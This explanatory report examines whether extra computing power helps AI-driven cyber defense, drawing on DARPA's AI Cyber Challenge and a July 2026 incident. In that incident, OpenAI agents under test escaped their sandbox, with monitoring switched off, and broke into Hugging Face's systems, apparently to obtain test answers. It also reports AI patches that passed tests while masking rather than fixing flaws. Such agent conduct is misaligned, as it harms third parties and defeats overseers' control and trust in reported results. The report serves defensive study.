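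A commenter in the Hacker News thread *AI cybersecurity is not proof of work* objected that an attacker needs to find only one flaw before the defender fixes it, while the defender eventually has to find them all. Repeated attempts make this worse for the defender. Crosley calculates that a model with a 30 percent chance of success on each attempt would succeed at least once in ten attempts about 97 percent of the time, if the attempts are independent and the target does not change.

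An invented example shows how much this costs the defender. Suppose a program has 20 flaws, and each run of a model has a 10 percent chance of finding any particular one. The defender goes first, makes N runs and fixes everything it finds. The attacker then makes ten runs and needs only one of the remaining flaws. A flaw survives the defender's search with probability 0.9^N, and ten runs by the attacker find a surviving flaw 65 percent of the time, so:

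chance that the attacker gets in = 1 − (1 − 0.9^N × 0.65)^20

| Defender's runs (N) | Attacker's runs | Chance that the attacker gets in |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 99 percent |
| 30 | 10 | 43 percent |
| 50 | 10 | 7 percent |
| 100 | 10 | Less than 0.1 percent |

With equal budgets the attacker almost always wins, but a defender who spends ten times as much as the attacker is nearly safe. The objection therefore shows that defenders must spend more, but it does not refute Breunig. Defenders with mobilized compute could plausibly outspend a hostile AI tenfold, and the attacker's advantage may even be a reason to give them more chips.

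The example assumes the defender fixes every flaw at once and every user installs the fix. The same commenter notes that attackers can work backwards from a published fix to the flaw it repairs, sometimes within hours, and then attack whoever has not installed it. Crosley cites an Anthropic report in which a researcher used GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, to do this with a fix for the Chrome browser. It took 20 minutes of the researcher's attention, eight hours of the model's work and $20.40. If a government used mobilized compute to fix hundreds of shared libraries in a week, organizations that update slowly could be in more danger for a while.

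### Better models or more tokens?

The example also assumes that the defender's model can find every flaw. In the most direct reply to Breunig, antirez denies this. In proof of work, enough guesses will always produce a valid answer. But a program can only run in so many meaningfully different ways, and a model can generate only so many ideas about it. Once repeated runs have exhausted those ideas, what the model can find depends on its intelligence.

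The example antirez gives is a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw combines a missing check, a number that overflows and a branch of code that runs when it should not, and a model has to recognize that these errors are dangerous together. When antirez tried a small open-weight model, it sometimes named one or two of the errors without understanding why the combination mattered. He adds that somewhat stronger models are less likely to report anything there, because they make fewer wild guesses but still cannot recognize the real problem.

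In the invented example, this means adding a flaw that only the attacker's model can find. If it finds the flaw in 10 percent of runs, the attacker has at least a 65 percent chance of succeeding within ten runs, however many runs the defender pays for.

Antirez's evidence is weak because it comes from one flaw and one small model, and a commenter on Hacker News objected that he should have tried stronger open models or a better harness. AISI's measurements support him, though. With 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o in August 2024 to 9.8 for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, almost six times as many. Using ten times as many tokens added at most 59 percent more steps. Mythos Preview's completions rose from 3 to 6 between two versions with the same token limit, although ten attempts each is a small sample. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11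 and then stalled. AISI does not know whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan.

More tokens can probably make up for a small difference in model quality. Another commenter would rather have GPT-5.4 than a hundred times as many tokens with GPT-3, which could not program at all, but was unsure about the same trade with GPT-5.2. A third pointed out that developers need more compute to train better models. However, training a leading model takes far longer than the days a crisis might allow.

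Breunig's essay allows for this objection. He wrote that his rule depends on models continuing to find exploits as spending rises, and would fail if they reached a point of diminishing security returns. He and antirez disagree about how soon a given model reaches that point. AISI has found it for weaker models on its simulated networks, but not for the strongest ones.

### Were defenders short of computing power in 2026?

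In spring 2026, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give roughly 70 more organizations access to Mythos Preview, which about 50 could already use, partly out of concern that computing power might be limited. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the presidential adviser David Sacks and other officials believed Anthropic had less compute than its competitors. Anthropic had signed deals for more, but the new capacity would take time to arrive. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* adds that officials also had security concerns.

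Anthropic denied that it was short of computing power, with its spokesperson saying that "Compute is not a constraint" (Axios, *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026). But Waters, in *Anthropic's Mythos cyber scare signals the economics of AI scarcity*, reports the security expert Bruce Schneier's view that Anthropic was already struggling to meet demand for its coding agent and could not have met demand for Mythos without restricting it. Both may be right, since a company could have enough chips for 120 selected organizations and far too few for everyone who wanted the model. None of these people published figures on Anthropic's spare capacity.

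Prices are only slightly more informative. Mythos Preview cost five times as much as Opus, which could reflect a shortage of computing power or a larger model that needs more of it. Mythos 5 later sold for 60 percent less than Mythos Preview, perhaps because the shortage had eased or because Anthropic had found a cheaper way to run the model.

Even if Anthropic was short of chips, giving chips directly to defenders outside the program would not have let them run Mythos Preview, because Anthropic keeps its models' parameters private. The chips would have had to go to Anthropic, and the White House would then have had to drop its security objection. Software companies without access were limited by permission, and Waters notes that they risked losing customers to rivals who could call their products "Mythos-vetted".

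Open-weight models have since made chips more useful to outsiders. AISI estimated in July that the best ones were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models at cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.3, whose weights came out at the end of August, built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on one public benchmark, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic figures that Crosley cites. By autumn, then, defenders and attackers with enough chips could run a model about as good at this task as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted in April, without needing anyone's permission.

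Defenders who already had a good model seem to have spent little on computing. AISI's engineering, security and cyber teams attacked their own platform for two weeks with several leading models and spent less than £1,000 on tokens. One model found a five-step route to other users' data for under £150. Asking a model to read the source code was the easiest method to start but took the most staff time. Many of the flaws that the model rated high or critical turned out to be minor or impossible to exploit, and only the most experienced engineers could tell which ones mattered. Crosley concludes that triage is now the obstacle. Teams in the AI Cyber Challenge, an American government contest for cyber reasoning systems, also left computing budgets unspent, and Anthropic says the limit is the work of verifying and fixing flaws. AISI thinks larger token budgets might have turned up more problems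 on its platform, but its engineers would have had to check those reports too.

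## How much of their computing budgets could the AI Cyber Challenge teams use?

AISI's engineers found only a small use for tokens, but they were attacking a single platform. The AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest that the US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, finished in August 2025, was a much larger test. In the final, seven cyber reasoning systems spent about 143 hours looking for flaws in open-source programs and trying to fix them, with no human intervention allowed. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on calls to commercial AI models.

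The AI Cyber Challenge is the closest case to an experiment on whether chips or preparation limits the computing power redirected to defense. All seven finalists had the same compute, and none had to negotiate for a model or for source code. But the contest cannot show what an unprepared team would have done, because DARPA had already eliminated 35 of the original 42 teams. The fullest account, *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), draws on the organizers' database, all seven teams' code, and discussions with organizers and teams. One co-author, Taesoo Kim, belongs to the winning team, which could have influenced the paper's conclusion that reliability decided the ranking.

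### How a cyber reasoning system finds and fixes a flaw

The organizers took 24 real programs, including the file-transfer tool curl and the network analyzer Wireshark, and planted flaws in most of them. They sent the programs out in seven phases. Teams had 12 hours for a task that covered a whole program and six hours for one that covered a recent change to a program.

All seven systems ran fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of altered inputs and watch for a crash. Fuzzers do better when they start from good sample inputs, called seeds, because random changes rarely produce a valid PDF or spreadsheet. In five of the systems, language models also searched for flaws. They read the code, listed suspicious places and wrote short scripts to produce inputs meant to trigger the flaws. The systems passed inputs that failed to the fuzzers, which could sometimes correct the byte or two that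 the model had got wrong.

An input that reliably crashes the program is a proof of vulnerability. The system runs it again to confirm the crash and groups crashes that seem to share a cause, to avoid repairing the same flaw twice. A model then looks for the root cause and writes a patch. To check the patch, the system rebuilds the program, replays the crashing input and usually runs the project's own tests. If any of these checks fails, the system gives the model the error to try again. One team, Shellphish, also fuzzed each patched program for five minutes.

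Fuzzers run on ordinary cloud processors, while the model credits paid for language models running on the AI companies' accelerators, so the credits are more like AI computing power redirected to defense.

A proof earned up to 2 points and a patch up to 6, and both values fell to half by the deadline. Teams could earn more by judging bug reports from other tools and by correctly linking a proof to its patch. The organizers multiplied each task's score by an accuracy factor, where r is the share of submissions that were accurate:

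accuracy factor = 1 − (1 − r)^4

A team that was right half the time lost only about 6 percent of its points. This penalty was mild enough for teams to make many attempts, so it probably explains little of their unspent money.

### What the teams spent

At the awards ceremony, the program's manager, Carney, said the seven teams had spent about $359,000 in total, including $82,000 on models (*Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*). They could have spent $945,000, so they used 38 percent. The breakdown by Zhang and colleagues adds up to about $355,500, and nearly all of the difference is in model spending.

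| Team, in order of finish | Cloud computing (share of budget) | Model credits (share of budget) | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | $73,900 (87%) | $29,400 (59%) | $103,300 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | $18,500 (22%) | $21,100 (42%) | $39,600 | 219.4 |
| Theori | $20,300 (24%) | $11,500 (23%) | $31,800 | 210.7 |
| Fuzzing Brain | $63,200 (74%) | $12,200 (24%) | $75,400 | 153.7 |
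| Shellphish | $54,900 (65%) | $2,900 (6%) | $57,800 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | $38,700 (46%) | $1,100 (2%) | $39,800 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | $7,100 (8%) | $600 (1%) | $7,800 | 9.6 |

Five of the seven teams used less than a quarter of their model credits. The unused share may be even larger, because DARPA's announcement can be read to mean that three AI companies each gave every team $50,000 in credits. Zhang and colleagues, however, put the total budget for the final at $50,000.

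The first three teams won prizes of $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second, calculated the computing cost per point as $263 for Team Atlanta, $181 for itself and $151 for Theori. Three of the teams that finished behind Trail of Bits and Theori spent more than either.

The organizers' first count of the planted flaws was too high. Carney's slides listed 70, of which the teams together found 54 (77 percent) and patched 43 (61 percent). According to a correction in DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the contest's administrator reviewed the count and lowered it to 63, which raises the shares to 86 and 68 percent. Zhang and colleagues also count 63. DARPA's text describes the 68 percent as the share of found flaws that were patched, but that share would be 80 percent (43 of 54), so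 the figure must be a share of all 63.

The teams also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA reported 18 in August 2025, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the teams patched 12.

### Why systems with money left stopped scoring

Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, scored almost 80 percent more than the runner-up. Its lead was visible by late in the second phase, but it gained most of it later, after its closest rivals had stopped working. The logs show no activity from Trail of Bits' system after the third phase or from Theori's after the fourth. Both had been competitive until then and had most of their cloud budgets left.

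Lacrosse is the clearest case of a team that could not use the compute it had. Its system produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw and then crashed because it ran out of resources, although the team had spent only 8 percent of its cloud budget. More machines would probably have produced more proofs of the same flaw.

Other failures came from programs that behaved in ways the systems did not expect:

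- Wireshark has 4.9 million lines of code and compiles into 47 separate test programs of about 455 megabytes each. Some systems ran out of disk space or memory while handling it.
- The image library libavif and the PDF library PDFBox supply their own fuzzing tools. These broke the setup steps of systems that expected the usual ones.
- One planted flaw in systemd, which manages services on Linux, crashes the program only on the second run. Systems that tested each input once threw away valid proofs.
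- Team Atlanta's system failed on every task involving Apache POI, a Java library for Office documents.

The team 42-b3yond-6ug lost the most to a single bug, which was in the component that submitted its patches. It scored 70.1 points for finding flaws, second only to Team Atlanta, but 14.2 for patches.

Many of the missed flaws were easy. To see how hard each was, Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on 16 processor cores for up to six hours, three times per target. It found 34 of the 63. They also gave the correct proofs to two simple patching agents, which correctly repaired 33 and 31 flaws. They conclude that a system that reliably applied these basic techniques would have finished in the top three. This slightly overstates what the techniques could do, because the fuzzer was pointed only at the parts of each program that contained a flaw, and the patching agents didn't have to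 find the flaws first.

The contest's design also explains some of this. The organizers made the Wireshark flaws easy to find because they wanted to test patching, and they released them in the later phases. Sixteen of the 63 planted flaws arrived from the third phase on, twelve of them in Wireshark, so a system that kept running could score points unavailable to rivals that had stopped.

The teams found 22 flaws that the ordinary fuzzer missed, mostly where an input had to follow a complicated format or pass through a step such as compression before reaching the faulty code. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of this to the language models. The model credits were therefore useful, but the teams got these results using less than a quarter of them.

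The rule against human help made every breakdown more damaging than it would be in a real crisis. An on-call engineer who knew Trail of Bits' system well enough to see what was wrong could have restarted it within hours.

### Patches that passed the tests and were wrong

A patch can stop a crash without repairing the underlying flaw. Zhang and colleagues manually checked patches from their two simple agents, which were Anthropic's general-purpose coding tool Claude Code and a small agent specialized in patching. Both ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Automated checks first tested whether the program still built, the crash was gone and the project's tests passed. Two reviewers then read each patch that passed these checks.

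| Agent | Flaws with a patch that passed the automatic tests | Flaws where reviewers rejected it | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53 | 20 | 38% |
| Specialized agent | 57 | 26 | 46% |

Several of the rejected patches stopped a bug's symptom without fixing its cause. For example, an agent would stop an endless loop by adding a fixed limit on the number of rounds. Others changed what the program does. One patch to libavif stopped the crash but produced the wrong colors at the edges of images, an error that none of the tests covered. In systemd, an agent created a memory leak by removing an instruction that frees memory.

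Running the models for both agents cost $341, while the manual check took two person-weeks. If that ratio is typical, a defender with more chips would get many more patches but would not have more people to review them.

The contest systems were mostly more accurate. By the contest's measure, 84 percent of Team Atlanta's patches and 79 percent of Trail of Bits' were accurate, against 32 percent for Theori and 23 percent for Fuzzing Brain. Theori and Fuzzing Brain submitted bursts of bad patches on one or two tasks, perhaps because several agents were working on the same flaw at once and the system did not remove duplicates. Without its 16.3-point penalty, Theori would have placed second. Shellphish submitted only 11 patches, all accurate, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that its strict filter and the particular flaws it worked on both helped.

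The teams' systems relied on models released by mid-2025, and later models may well make fewer of these mistakes. The problem remained the following spring, though. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) describes a manual review of 630 AI-generated patches in which 20 to 40 percent were wrong despite passing every automatic test. The same research found that spare compute can improve accuracy if several systems each write a patch and a selection step picks the one most likely to be correct. The result is at least as good as the best single system's. This reduces the number of wrong patches but does not show a maintainer which of the remaining ones are wrong.

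### What two years of preparation bought

By the final, the seven teams had been building their systems for up to two years. Trail of Bits says each finalist received $2 million to improve its system during the last of those years. That totals $14 million, or about $39 for every dollar of computing the teams used in the final. The comparison is rough because the $2 million was also a prize for reaching the final, and teams may have spent it in different ways.

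Five teams prepared by gathering seeds from public databases before the contest began. In *Two-year Recap*, lkmidas describes how his team, 42-b3yond-6ug, collected inputs that had triggered past flaws in open-source software and sorted them by file type. When a completely unfamiliar program arrived, a small model would read its code and choose which file types to try. Without that collection, the fuzzers would have spent their first hours finding valid inputs.

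The semifinal in August 2024 lasted one day and had no rehearsals. The team's system scored nothing on one or two of the five programs because of build errors nobody had seen before, and the team learned the value of testing. For the final, it gathered more than 200 known bugs in over 80 projects to practice on, though only about 80 bugs in 40 projects were usable.

Before the scored round, the organizers held three unscored ones under the same conditions, each larger than the last. According to lkmidas, the first two broke his team's system in many places:

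| Rehearsal | What failed | What the team did |
|---|---|---|
| First | The collection of seeds grew so large that the main fuzzers stopped halfway | Added a component that keeps only the useful seeds |
| First | Crashes arrived faster than the system could sort them | Rewrote the sorting to run faster |
| First | An analysis tool could not read code in a newer version of C | Rebuilt the tool |
| Second | The new seed component was too slow | Wrote a faster method |
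| Second | The system hit the AI companies' limits on how fast it could call their models | Rationed model calls between components |
| Second | The message system that linked the components crashed under load | Made each component recover from such errors |

Most of these problems appear only at large scale, and a bigger computing budget would have made several of them worse. Rate limits on model calls also matter for computing power redirected to defense, because a team with plenty of credits may be unable to spend them quickly unless the provider has agreed to a higher limit beforehand.

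The failure of 42-b3yond-6ug's patch submission in the final supports the same conclusion. The organizers announced their last rulings on duplicate patches after the third rehearsal, and very close to the deadline the team wrote new components to decide which patches to submit. On the Open Source Security Foundation's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), Diecks, who leads the foundation's work on the contest, mentions a team that generated patches very well but lost points after a late change to its system. He does not name the team, but it is very probably 42-b3yond-6ug.

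All seven teams had the same three rehearsals, and several systems still failed. Trail of Bits tested its whole system after every code change, a practice lkmidas envied, but the system showed no activity after the third phase. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless report that the rehearsals let organizers and teams fix problems that would otherwise have caused failures in the final.

The teams found 37 percent of the planted flaws in the semifinal and 86 percent in the final. This increase doesn't show how much preparation helped, because the final also had a computing budget hundreds of times larger, newer models and a format that was easier to handle.

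### The case that computing power still mattered

The organizers made the budgets generous so that a shortage of resources would not limit what teams could try, so unspent money is partly what they intended. The unspent money shows that compute beyond their budgets would not have helped most teams, but the teams might have done much worse with a tenth as much. Nobody varied the budgets, so the contest provides no direct measure of how much an extra dollar improved results.

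The winner also used the largest share of both budgets. Ranking the teams by model spending gives the same order as the final scores, except that Theori and Fuzzing Brain are swapped. Ranking them by cloud spending gives a much poorer match. Trail of Bits concluded that money for language models is well spent. This is probably the best evidence in the contest for Breunig's view that the side with more tokens wins.

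However, Team Atlanta's high spending was partly a result of its reliability, because its system kept running through phases in which Trail of Bits and Theori had stopped. Team Atlanta had also designed its system to use a great deal of compute. It combined several independent ways of finding bugs with eight patching agents, and stopped work on a flaw as soon as one agent produced a valid patch. Lacrosse had the same budget but no comparable way to use it.

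Some teams may also have limited their spending on purpose. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *OSS-CRS* that a single system without spending controls can cost more than $1,000 an hour. At that rate, the $50,000 in model credits would have lasted about two days of a six-day contest. Teams could not know how many tasks were still to come, so each built its own software to ration spending. A cautious limit would leave money unspent even if more tokens would have helped.

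Team Atlanta appears to have come close to a limit on compute. Its system allowed 30 minutes for each patch so that it could handle dozens of tasks at once, and building Wireshark took most of that time. In the laboratory, one of the team's agents could repair a Wireshark flaw that the full system missed in the contest. More cloud money might have allowed more time for each patch, although the team left about $11,000 of its cloud budget unspent.

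The supply of flaws was also limited. Trail of Bits's total spending was about $2,100 for each of its 19 accepted patches. At that price, the $586,000 that the seven teams left unspent would have paid for about 280 more patches, but only 20 planted flaws remained unpatched at the end. Real software contains many more flaws, so a defender in a crisis might find more to spend money on. The flaws left in the contest were hard to patch, though. Some involved encryption steps that the models kept getting wrong, and no system, nor either of the simple agents, produced a valid patch for seven of the Java flaws. The teams submitted their patches, on average, about a quarter of the way through each task's time. Early submissions earned more points, but the timing also fits antirez's argument that a model soon stops producing new ideas about a program, whatever the remaining budget.

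### What has become of the systems

DARPA required the finalists to release their systems as open source. Four did so on the day of the awards and the others soon afterwards, so in principle any defender with enough compute could run them. But Chin and colleagues found in March 2026 that all seven remained largely unusable outside the teams that built them. Each team had built its system for the contest's cloud setup, which the organizers had since shut down. Atlantis needs more than 20 virtual machines and 42 terabytes of cloud storage, and it cannot take on a new program without its original environment.

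This may be somewhat too harsh. Four teams have published simpler versions or instructions for running their systems on a single machine, and Trail of Bits says its system runs on a laptop. Chin and colleagues changed "all seven" to "the majority" in their abstract for an August conference. They also have a reason to stress the problem, since their paper presents a solution to it.

That solution is OSS-CRS, a common framework on which different systems can run, exchange results and share a fixed budget. It accepts any program already set up for OSS-Fuzz, Google's public fuzzing service, which covers more than 1,000 projects. Chin and colleagues moved Atlantis onto it and found 10 previously unknown bugs in eight projects, three of them serious. The Open Source Security Foundation adopted the framework in April 2026. Diecks reports that by then Team Atlanta had used it to find 25 vulnerabilities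 in 16 projects, including the programming language PHP.

Other teams have gone on to work with individual projects, helped by further DARPA funding. According to the podcast, 42-b3yond-6ug has had fixes accepted into the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and Fuzzing Brain has had fixes accepted into CUPS, a widely used printing system. Some maintainers found it too aggressive for a team to introduce itself with a patch, so the foundation's working group suggested that teams first report the flaw with evidence and attach the patch for the maintainers to consider.

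If a government had given its defenders thousands of chips and the winning system between the awards in August 2025 and the release of OSS-CRS the following spring, it would still have had to rebuild the cloud environment the system ran on before they could use it. Somebody also has to keep updating each working system as AI companies and cloud providers change their services.

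## Were models and detection systems ready when AI agents broke into Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems, apparently to find the answers to the test. No person directed the individual steps. Hugging Face had an alarm system, its own accelerators and engineers who work with AI models every day, but it had not approved and tested a model for investigating an attack. Its security staff learned during the intrusion that the models they tried first would not accept the work, whereas the contest teams had known in advance which models they could call and that those models would accept it.

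### How long the attack lasted

Published accounts differ on how long the attack lasted. Hugging Face wrote on July 16 that the intruder had moved through its systems over a weekend. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, called it a four-day intrusion, and Fortune (2026) dated the whole attack from July 9 to July 13. Dubach explains most of the difference in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The campaign that Hugging Face could reconstruct lasted about four and a half days, but the agents spent only the last two and a half inside the company's systems. Hugging Face later corrected its wording on this point.

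noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a company blog's summary of the detailed report that Hugging Face issued on July 27, gives the number of recovered actions for each day.

| Day (July 2026) | Recovered actions | Where the agents were |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 | 3,779 | Mostly on other parties' systems |
| Friday 10 | 1,135 | Mostly on other parties' systems |
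| Saturday 11 | 7,677 | Entered Hugging Face's production systems |
| Sunday 12 | 3,892 | Inside |
| Monday 13 | 1,130 | Inside, until Hugging Face cut off their access |

The two and a half days are a better measure of the defense because Hugging Face had little chance of seeing what happened on other companies' machines. The last three days account for 12,699 of the 17,613 actions, or 72 percent.

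### The alarms that nobody connected in time

The language model that sorted Hugging Face's security records was the part of the defense that was ready, and it detected the intruder. The company cut off the agents and began its investigation before OpenAI made contact.

Hugging Face could have detected the attack sooner. According to noze, several layers of its security software produced alerts, but these were given too low a priority, so nobody connected them while the attack was running. SANS adds that each of the agents' early probes looked minor and fell below the threshold for alerting a person. Hugging Face later changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The agents had entered on a Saturday, so the change suggests that weekend cover was part of the problem.

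More compute might have helped a little. Companies set alarm thresholds because people cannot read every minor alert, but a model with enough accelerator-hours could read them all and look for connections. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends roughly this kind of detection, which links activity across systems and accounts instead of judging alerts one at a time. However, Hugging Face had a model and accelerators that weekend. It lacked rules for combining weak signals and waking somebody up, and extra chips on Saturday night would not have provided them.

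Some of the defense came from ordinary access controls, which need no AI. Dubach notes that they refused 84 operations against stores of passwords and keys, although the agents still reached one file that held 136 keys.

OpenAI had far more chips than Hugging Face (over a million H100-equivalents) and the strongest models involved, but it identified the attack later, probably in large part because its monitoring was off. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, OpenAI had switched off safeguards for the test, including the monitoring meant to catch an agent acting outside its sandbox. OpenAI (2026) says that its security team found the unusual activity internally. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned its agents were responsible on July 20, a week after the intrusion ended, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials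 and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) suggests that OpenAI had earlier chances to act.

### Why the investigators changed models

After the alarm, Hugging Face needed to know what the agents had done, which passwords they had taken and which traces were false. Its staff first tried commercial models that run on the providers' servers, which noze and *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identify as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Claude Fable. The providers' guardrails blocked the requests. According to noze, Hugging Face complained that the guardrails treated analyzing an attack the same as launching one.

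The team then installed the open-weight GLM-5.2 from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) on Hugging Face's own machines. They used it to decode data that the agents had scrambled and to build an interface for reading the record. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also used the model to detect the attack. In its own statement, Hugging Face credits GLM-5.2 only with the analysis afterwards.

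The investigation depended on data that more computing power could not have produced. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by skybrian, quotes the company's explanation that the agents had run their campaign from an outside provider's machine, and that Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' own logs from it while stopping the intrusion. Staff matched these against records from the company's servers. Without the agents' logs, a defender would have had much less to analyze, and without its own logs it would have had nothing to match them with.

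Hugging Face's claim that the analysis took hours instead of days is hard to check, because the company has not published how many hours it took and the "days" are its own estimate. The company considered it impractical to reconstruct 17,600 actions by hand, so it is believable that the analysis was faster, but how much faster is uncertain.

The hours also cover only the first pass. Hugging Face published its first statement three days after cutting off the agents and the detailed report two weeks after. On July 30 it corrected the report's description of which outside services the agents had used. Responders also had to deal with invented evidence. According to SANS, pieces of benchmark code looked so much like real malicious software that the team rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. A faster model would not have shortened the rebuilding or most of the human checking.

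### What running GLM-5.2 requires

Chips still mattered in this case, because the switch was possible only with suitable hardware. GLM-5.2 has about 743 billion parameters. It uses roughly 39 billion of them for each token, but all of them normally have to fit in the accelerators' memory. At one byte (8 bits) per parameter, they take up about 743 gigabytes.

According to *zai-org/GLM-5.2*, a setup guide from the makers of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, this version fits on one server with eight H200 accelerators. Each H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, for a total of 1,128, which leaves about 385 for the text the model is working on once the model is loaded. To use the model's full capacity of a million tokens at once, an operator needs eight of the newer B200s, which have 180 gigabytes each.

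Hugging Face used a compressed version from Nvidia that stores many of the parameters in 4 bits and takes up about 465 gigabytes. Compression can make a model less accurate, but NVIDIA (2026) found little difference on its own tests. For example, the score on graduate-level science questions fell from 89.52 to 89.39, and the score on scientific programming from 49.85 to 49.04. None of these tests involves reading attack logs.

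The table adds rental prices from Spheron, which sells access to such hardware, and a smaller version described by Yotta Labs (2026), another seller.

| Version of GLM-5.2 | Size | Accelerators | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 743 GB | 8 H200s | $38 |
| 8-bit, with a million tokens at once | 743 GB | 8 B200s | $81 |
| Nvidia's 4-bit version, which Hugging Face used | 465 GB | 8 B200s | $81 |
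| Smaller 4-bit version | 372 GB | 4 H200s | $19 |

One server could probably have analyzed the whole log within a day. The vLLM guide reports more than 70 tokens per second for a single request on eight H20s, an Nvidia chip weaker than the H200, and limits that server to 16 requests at a time. If the model wrote 1,000 tokens, including its reasoning, about each of the 17,600 actions, it would produce 17.6 million tokens. That would take about 70 hours with one request at a time, or a little over four hours with 16 running at full speed. Parallel requests slow each other down, so the real time would be longer, but a few servers would still finish within hours.

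This is very little compute compared with what a government might hand over. Ten thousand accelerators could run 1,250 copies of the model, and this investigation could have kept perhaps a handful of them busy. More chips could have helped with other work, such as searching every other system the agents might have reached. In late July, OpenAI was still finding more accounts that its models had used, and many copies of a model can share the work of reading records of past runs.

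Renting eight B200s at Spheron's price would cost about $13,700 for a week or $710,000 for a year. Few organizations would pay for a year of idle accelerators, so many would have to rent after an attack starts. Renting requires an account, a large enough quota and permission to put stolen passwords on someone else's computers. Yotta Labs also offers GLM-5.2 as an online service, so a company can use the model without running any hardware, but then the evidence leaves its network.

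A 465-gigabyte file takes about an hour to download at one gigabit per second and about ten hours at a tenth of that speed. Nvidia distributes its version through Hugging Face, so a defender who waited until an attack had taken Hugging Face offline would have had to find a copy elsewhere.

Smaller organizations are probably much further from being able to do this. One reader of Hugging Face's statement asked whether a company without a server full of accelerators could mount such a defense with a small model. Another replied that four of Nvidia's desktop AI computers could run GLM-5.2 well enough for an investigation, but neither offered a test. Hugging Face also had employees who could get a very large model working during an emergency. A hospital or a water utility might take days to make the same switch, or might never make it.

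### The lessons that defenders drew

Hugging Face advised defenders to prepare for incidents by choosing and testing a capable model that runs on their own infrastructure. It added that this was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and it shared its experience with the providers.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) followed a July 23 meeting that nearly 700 heads of corporate security attended. It recommends that companies arrange a backup model in advance, as they would put an incident-response firm on retainer. The alliance wants security teams to confirm within a month that their AI models, including the open-weight backup, can analyze malicious code during a live response. It also recommends exercises that cover a model refusing to cooperate and fast-rising token use. Rising token use could leave a long investigation short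 of compute, though Hugging Face did not report such a shortage.

The alliance credits the recovery to changing stolen credentials in bulk, replacing servers from clean copies, and rebuilding the timeline with AI. Only the last uses AI compute. How quickly a company can replace credentials and servers depends on how it organized its systems beforehand.

Some of the people giving this advice have an interest in it. Forlini notes that Hugging Face's business depends on open models and that its chief executive, Clem Delangue, has opposed rules that would restrict them. Rob Lee, who wrote the SANS commentary, also co-wrote the post-mortem and tells readers to discount his enthusiasm. The basic facts are less doubtful, because OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face had already begun its reconstruction with open-source models when the two companies connected.

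The advice is also hard to follow because open-weight models improve so quickly that a team has to repeat the testing every few months or accept a weaker backup than it could have. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in mid-June, and Nvidia published a compressed version on June 25, 16 days before the agents entered Hugging Face. A company that had approved a backup model in the spring would have had an older one.

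### How verified access is supposed to prevent refusals

Guardrails rely mostly on the text of a request, which gives the provider little basis for telling an investigator from an attacker when both paste in the same malicious command. Verified-access programs add information about the person asking. A security team applies, and the provider checks who its members are and what they do before allowing them work that it would otherwise block.

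OpenAI runs Trusted Access for Cyber, which SC Media describes as part of its Daybreak initiative. Anthropic has the Cyber Verification Program and Project Glasswing. These programs stop models from refusing participating defenders' requests while keeping the guardrails for everyone else, and they can give defenders a stronger model than any open-weight one.

OpenAI added Hugging Face to its program after the attack. It announced this on July 21, eight days after Hugging Face shut the agents out and five days after Hugging Face published its first findings. Enrolling earlier might not have helped, since the models that refused came from Anthropic. A team that wants to choose its model in an emergency needs separate approval from each provider.

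SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026) reports that Diana Kelley, the head of security at Noma Security, said no leading provider offered verified incident responders a way around the refusals. That claim is too strong, because OpenAI's program already existed, but she is right that a program for security teams who have applied in advance is different from one that a victim can join on the night of an attack. Rob Lee argues more bluntly in the SANS commentary that an exception process is not a fallback, while a tested model is.

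Others blame the guardrails themselves. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue" (Forlini quotes the post). His argument is strongest for reading logs, which defenders need to do constantly and which helps attackers comparatively little. It is weaker for writing new attacks, where the best American models were still ahead of the open ones in July. Verified access is meant to avoid this choice by giving trusted teams a less restricted model, but an intruder who steals a team's login could get that model too. The agents at Hugging Face stole credentials in large numbers.

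In September 2026, providers still limited their models' strongest hacking abilities to vetted users. In its announcement *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI said it planned to widen access through Daybreak and loosen the model's cyber safeguards there, while the public version refused advanced requests. A defender without approval could therefore find a newer, more capable public model just as unhelpful as the ones Hugging Face tried.

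### When a model disappears

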